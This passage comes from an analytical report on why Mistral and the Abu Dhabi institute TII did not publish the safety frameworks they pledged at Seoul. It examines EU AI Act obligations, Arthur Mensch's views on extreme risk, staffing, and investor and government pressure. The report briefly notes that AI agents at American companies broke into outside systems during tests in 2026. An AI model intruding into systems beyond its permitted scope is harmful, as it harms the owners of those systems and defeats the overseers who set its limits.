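The Code came out a week after the letter, and Mistral quickly said it would sign. MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025), an official statement from 1 August, lists Mistral among the initial signatories. Signing was a real commitment, and Meta refused to make it. It was also the convenient choice for a company that sells to European governments, since the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance another way.

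These actions fit the common pattern of a company opposing a law, trying to delay it and then accepting it. They are hard to describe as reliance on the law, at least in February 2025. Mistral may still have given the Seoul deadline a low priority because it expected EU rules to settle the matter eventually. It may also have worried that if it published thresholds while the Code was being negotiated, supporters of stricter rules could cite them as proof that even Mistral accepted such limits. Both motives are guesses, and Mistral has mentioned neither.

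### Companies that did both

Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have signed the Code, counting xAI, which accepted only the safety chapter. All of them faced the same European rules in February 2025.

| Seoul signatories | Number | Framework by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Later signed the Code's safety chapter | 9 | 7 (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI) |
| Did not sign it | 11 | 4 (G42, Magic, Meta, Naver) |

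The two Code signatories without a Seoul framework were Mistral and IBM, and IBM had at least published a different document. The first row has a much higher rate than the second, the opposite of what we would expect if preparing for the Act had led companies to skip the voluntary framework. The comparison is rough, because most of the companies in the first row are large American developers that had already started on safety frameworks for other reasons, and none of the nine had signed the Code by the Paris summit. Still, it shows that the prospect of EU duties did not stop companies from publishing. Cohere is the most useful example because its size and customers are the closest to Mistral's.

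Mistral is based in the EU, unlike the other eight, but this makes little difference to its legal duties under the Act. Those duties depend on whether a company offers its model in the EU, so they apply to OpenAI as well.

### Why the explanation fails for TII

The Act can also apply to TII in Abu Dhabi. It covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and offering a model for free can count. People in Europe can download Falcon. The Act's definition requires commercial activity, and there is some doubt about whether a government research institute that gives its models away meets that requirement, but TII could not safely assume that it was exempt.

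Even so, the Act would require very little of TII. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that open-source providers are exempt from this requirement and from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Falcon's licence might not qualify as open source, since it binds users to an acceptable-use policy that TII can change. TII would then need a representative and some technical documents, but still no Framework, because even the largest known Falcon models used well under half of the 10^25 FLOP above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission could designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, but it would have no obvious reason to choose Falcon.

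TII is not on the Commission's list of Code signatories either. So TII had no European framework, public or private, that could have replaced the one it promised in Seoul, and none was coming.

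## Disbelief in extreme risks and weak pressure to publish

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has argued since before the Seoul summit that the gravest warnings about AI lack evidence. A company that believes this has little reason to write a framework for those dangers. But Mensch already held these views when Mistral promised a framework at Seoul, so they can't fully explain why the company didn't publish one. It also matters that Mistral faced very minor consequences for breaking its promise. Mensch is not known to have connected his views with the missing framework, so any link between them is an inference.

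### What Mensch said before Mistral signed

In a public interview with the investor Elad Gil, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI* (undated, but seemingly from about March 2024), Mensch complained that people were merging very different debates. He called existential risk "ill defined" and said it had little scientific evidence behind it. He said the claim that language models could help make biological weapons was also "lacking evidence". He wanted to concentrate on controlling what a deployed model says, handling its biases, and evaluating both.

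He did worry about some harms, calling cloned voices and deepfakes "very concerning", but said Mistral had avoided them by sticking to text. He told Gil that generating text was "never an enabler of very harmful behavior". He thought even misinformation was limited by how widely people could spread it, and hardly at all by how much they could write.

This was a defensible reading of the evidence on biological weapons at the time. In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment in which access to a language model gave people no statistically significant advantage in planning a biological attack. The claim about text was much too strong, though, because the text a language model writes includes computer code. Mensch named coding as one of the main uses of Mistral's models in the same interview.

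He made similar remarks in the weeks around the pledge. Fortune (2024) reported in April that he had described the industry's fascination with machines that surpass humans as "very religious". In May, the month Mistral signed, he said in TIME's interview *Mistral AI's CEO on Microsoft and Europe's AI Ecosystem*, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models." He also called the EU AI Act "very workable", because Mistral already documented how it evaluated its models. He may have meant ordinary performance tests, but those documents at least gave Mistral a starting point for a framework.

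A company that doubts extreme risks can still write a framework without difficulty. Mistral could have promised to withhold any model that gave real help in making biological weapons and, if Mensch was right about them, expected never to have to do so. Tests that found no danger would have supported his argument.

Meta published its framework even though Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, had dismissed claims of existential risk as complete nonsense. But LeCun did not run Meta, whereas Mensch runs Mistral and could decide that a framework wasn't worth writing.

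### "Distraction tactics" and "negligence"

Mensch later came to argue that talk of extreme risk benefits the companies that engage in it, which suggests a stronger motive for not publishing.

Mensch attended the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI had just proposed an international body for AI modelled on the nuclear watchdog, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI. "These are mostly distraction tactics," Mensch said, according to Le Monde's *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Greek daily Τα Νέα's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026) reports that he called the extreme risks science fiction and said that talk of them was an entirely calculated diversion. He saw AI's influence on how people think and vote as the real danger.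 He described ChatGPT and Grok as potential instruments of thought control, and said the people who controlled such tools were the ones warning about catastrophe.

This is a serious concern. The EU's Code of Practice also covers it, and Mensch could have built his own framework around it.

By the autumn, several AI agents at American companies had broken into outside systems during tests. In a television interview on 29 September, Mensch said the American debate had served as cover for the "negligence" of some of his competitors. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales* (2026), reports that he also acknowledged that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects. He wanted companies to monitor and contain them better, but opposed slowing down work on stronger models. Mistral sells monitoring and containment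 systems, so it would benefit if companies followed this advice. TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* points out that Mensch was not calling the problem invented.

On French radio the following week, he said the incidents came from faults in design and supervision and did not show that AI could act independently of its developers. According to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA y prevé cambios* (2026), he added that AI is still software running on physical machines that their operators can switch off.

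Faulty supervision probably explains much of what happened, but that is a reason for a developer to write down how it will supervise its models and what it will do if supervision fails. A developer also cannot switch off an open-weight model that someone else is running.

ABC Color also reports Mensch's claim that large companies may stress the risks to limit competition. He had told the National Assembly that May that regulation brings extra costs only fairly solid companies can bear, and that whenever Brussels writes new rules, American companies have far more lobbyists there to shape them. As a result, he argued, rules meant to protect European start-ups end up helping their largest competitors.

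The economics are plausible, since a company with ten thousand employees can afford a compliance team more easily than one with fifty. But that doesn't show the risks are imaginary, since a company can profit from a true warning. Mistral profits from the opposite message, because it sells itself as the alternative to the companies giving the warnings. Some of those companies' recent decisions have also been expensive for a marketing exercise. In September OpenAI gave up the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after concluding that the model did not meet its safety standards.

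The belief that rivals use extreme risks to obtain favourable rules could explain the missing framework better than simple doubt could. Someone who only thinks the risks are exaggerated might sign a document about them to be polite, but someone who holds this belief would worry that publishing thresholds would lend the rivals' case some credibility. However, the clearest versions of the charge date from 2026, and Mistral missed its deadline in February 2025. Mensch was already complaining about a "big movement against open source AI" in the interview with Gil, so he may have thought this way earlier, but that is a guess.

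Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, said in May 2026 that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence would probably arrive very soon, and he worried that Europe might not have access to it, according to tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*. That week, Mensch responded to Pope Leo XIV's call for AI to be "disarmed". Gizmodo's *Mistral CEO Says the Pope’s Comments Are a Big Problem* quotes him as saying that Europe needed its own capabilities as long as its adversaries were threatening it. So by 2026 Mistral's leaders took very capable AI seriously, including as a military matter, and mainly doubted that it would escape control or cause a catastrophe. Even with those doubts, they would have plenty to assess before releasing a model.

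### What he told the National Assembly

On 12 May 2026, Mensch testified under oath to an inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology. One deputy asked him whether Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, was as powerful as people said.

Mensch answered that one of his American competitors was very good at the "marketing of fear". People were talking about models that could orchestrate attacks, discover vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. But this ability had been growing for six months, he said, in a linear and predictable way, and at every developer at the same time. The official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), then has him claim that Mistral's own models could discover all the vulnerabilities credited to Mythos. (The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan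 military* has him saying outright that models can now orchestrate attacks. In the record he presents that as something people say, and vouches only for the ability to find flaws.)

He may have overstated what Mistral's models could do, since he gave the deputies no test results and a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced where it is. He was trying to make Anthropic's model sound ordinary, not conceding an extreme risk.

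If Mensch was right, though, the case for a framework is stronger. Anthropic could limit who used Mythos, but if models from several developers can find the same flaws, and some of those developers publish their weights, many more people can look for flaws to exploit. And if the ability grows predictably, a developer can estimate when its next model will cross a threshold, which makes thresholds more practical. Mensch instead concluded that France should control the technology itself and never let Mythos scan the army's code. His testimony is also hard to reconcile with his statement two years earlier that generating text never enables very harmful behaviour.

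Mensch's answer to a question about ethical limits points to another possible reason why Mistral had no framework. He said a company could not claim the legitimacy to define the ethical rules for military uses itself. Mistral would explain how reliable its tools were, and the army, which had democratic legitimacy, would decide what to do with them. Under the same principle, parliaments would set the thresholds for severe risks. This view is respectable and many critics of voluntary pledges share it, but it fits poorly with Mistral's earlier lobbying against binding rules. Mensch was speaking only about defence, so extending his answer to the missing framework is an inference.

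### Whether Mistral had too few people

A simpler explanation is that Mistral was small and busy. It had fewer than a hundred employees when it signed, and Mensch told TIME that it had spent only a little over €25 million in twelve months. Two weeks before the Paris summit, Fortune (2025) still described it as having a smaller staff and less computing power than its rivals.

Magic, a San Francisco start-up that develops AI for programmers, is the best test of this explanation. It had about two dozen employees in the summer of 2024, far fewer than Mistral, yet it published an AGI Readiness Policy that July, which METR counts among the published frameworks. Magic kept the work manageable by committing to a full set of dangerous-capability tests only once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark. Until then it mainly had to run that benchmark, which a company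 selling coding models would probably do anyway.

Mistral could have used a similar trigger. Magic had a narrower product and plenty of money from investors, but Mistral was well funded too. It raised $645 million in June 2024, the month after it signed, and a framework like Magic's would have cost very little of that.

Magic also published its policy about seven months before it signed the Seoul commitments, so it was under no obligation to do so. The policy's title suggests that Magic's founders expected AI to become extremely capable and wanted to prepare. Magic is only one company, but it took the danger seriously and published despite being much smaller than Mistral, which did not publish even though it had promised to. This fits the disbelief explanation better than the staffing one.

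Staffing could still have mattered in a narrower way, because a framework at a company of Mistral's size would have needed the founders' time. Mensch told Gil that he had been surprised by how much he had to represent the company, and that Mistral would rather have avoided being "drawn into political stuff". The founders were already tired of policy and had models to train, so they may have put the framework off until the deadline passed. This is a guess, but it would explain the missing framework at least as well as a deliberate refusal would.

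By May 2026 Mistral had about 1,000 employees. Mensch told the inquiry that five of them worked on regulatory compliance, which he found tiresome but affordable, and that a dedicated team handled security and safety. Whatever Mistral's staffing was in early 2025, a lack of staff can't explain why it still had no framework in May 2026.

### Who could have pressed Mistral

Signing in Seoul put Mistral, then barely a year old, on the same list as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which was useful to a company that had told TIME it intended to "compete on the frontier". After signing, Mistral would have faced pressure to publish a framework only if someone with influence over it cared whether it did.

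Mistral's customers had influence but wanted things other than a safety framework. Those Mensch named to the inquiry included the bank BNP Paribas, the oil company TotalEnergies, the carmaker Stellantis and the French employment agency. He said that customers ask Mistral to make the code its models write more secure, and that it gives them tools to check that their applications do what they want. Help with biological weapons endangers the public at large, so a single customer gains almost nothing by negotiating over it. No public body is known to have asked for a framework either, though public bodies might be expected to take a broader view and Mensch estimated that they provided about 20% of Mistral's software revenue.

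Investors had even less reason to ask for a framework. In May 2026 Mensch put Mistral's value at €12 billion. By September, two months after the company came last in the safety ranking, investors valued it at more than €21 billion. Samsung, which led that funding round, had no framework for severe risks either. An earlier backer, the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, had promoted Mensch's views on regulation. Three days after the pledge, it republished an interview with him in *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024). The missing framework may have cost Mistral some investment, but any effect was too small to notice.

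As host of the Paris summit, the French government was in the best position to ask Mistral for a framework, but it also badly wanted the company to succeed. By April 2024 it had singled out Mistral as its best hope for a national champion and lobbied EU policymakers on the company's behalf, according to The Japan Times' *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ sets sights on tech giants in U.S* (2024). France's former digital minister, Cédric O, was one of Mistral's co-founders, and the French armed forces have since agreed to use its models. Given these interests, the government would have embarrassed itself by complaining publicly about the framework, though it may have raised the matter privately. The Paris organisers planned no follow-up for any signatory.

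The parliamentary inquiry did not mention the Seoul commitments either, though it questioned Mensch for ninety minutes and two deputies asked about his company's ethical limits. The deputies had come to discuss dependence on American technology, so the omission is understandable, but it also suggests that the pledge had little place in French politics two years after Mistral made it.

### TII and G42

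Mensch's opinions are not evidence about TII, and there is no basis for attributing his doubts to its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj. It is therefore pure speculation that disbelief in extreme risks kept TII from publishing a framework.

The evidence on pressure is a little better, because G42, another Abu Dhabi developer, did publish a framework. Both G42 and TII have close ties to the emirate's rulers. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, and TII belongs to a government research council. Their shared home government therefore probably doesn't explain why G42 published and TII did not, unless it treated them differently in private.

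G42 had more to gain from reassuring Americans. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to the UAE, and American officials worried about G42's links with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. G42 cut back those links. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its own president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about developing AI securely and responsibly.

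Publishing a detailed safety framework was an easy way for G42 to support those assurances. It was planning data centres that would need far more American chips, and it had a director from a company that was also writing a framework. This motive is inferred, since G42 is not known to have said that it published to secure chips, and there is no sign that the US government made a framework a condition of any licence. G42 may also have thought that the risks were real.

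Mistral had its own partnership with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, which gave it computing power and access to Microsoft's customers. That partnership did not lead to a framework. Mensch told TIME that Mistral used four cloud providers and did not depend on any one of them, and France was an ally whose companies could buy American chips without the scrutiny G42 faced. If outside pressure explains G42's framework, that pressure probably came more from G42's need for Washington's approval than from Microsoft as a business partner.

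TII also depended on American technology, since it trained Falcon 180B in Amazon's cloud. But its later, smaller models required much less hardware, so it needed less from the US government than G42 did.

TII also faced little commercial pressure. As a state institute, it has no private shareholders who might fear for their investment. It gives most of its models away, and people who download Falcon for free have no contract to withhold. The research council set up a separate company, AI71, to sell products based on Falcon, so a business with questions about safety would probably have dealt with AI71.

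The remaining source of pressure was the government of Abu Dhabi, which owns TII and could have ordered it to publish a framework. France could only have tried to persuade Mistral. The simplest inference is that nobody senior in Abu Dhabi considered a framework for Falcon important, perhaps because G42's framework already showed that the emirate took the subject seriously.

The lack of a framework did not stop American companies from working with TII. In September 2025, seven months after the deadline, TII and Nvidia announced a joint laboratory for AI and robotics in Abu Dhabi.
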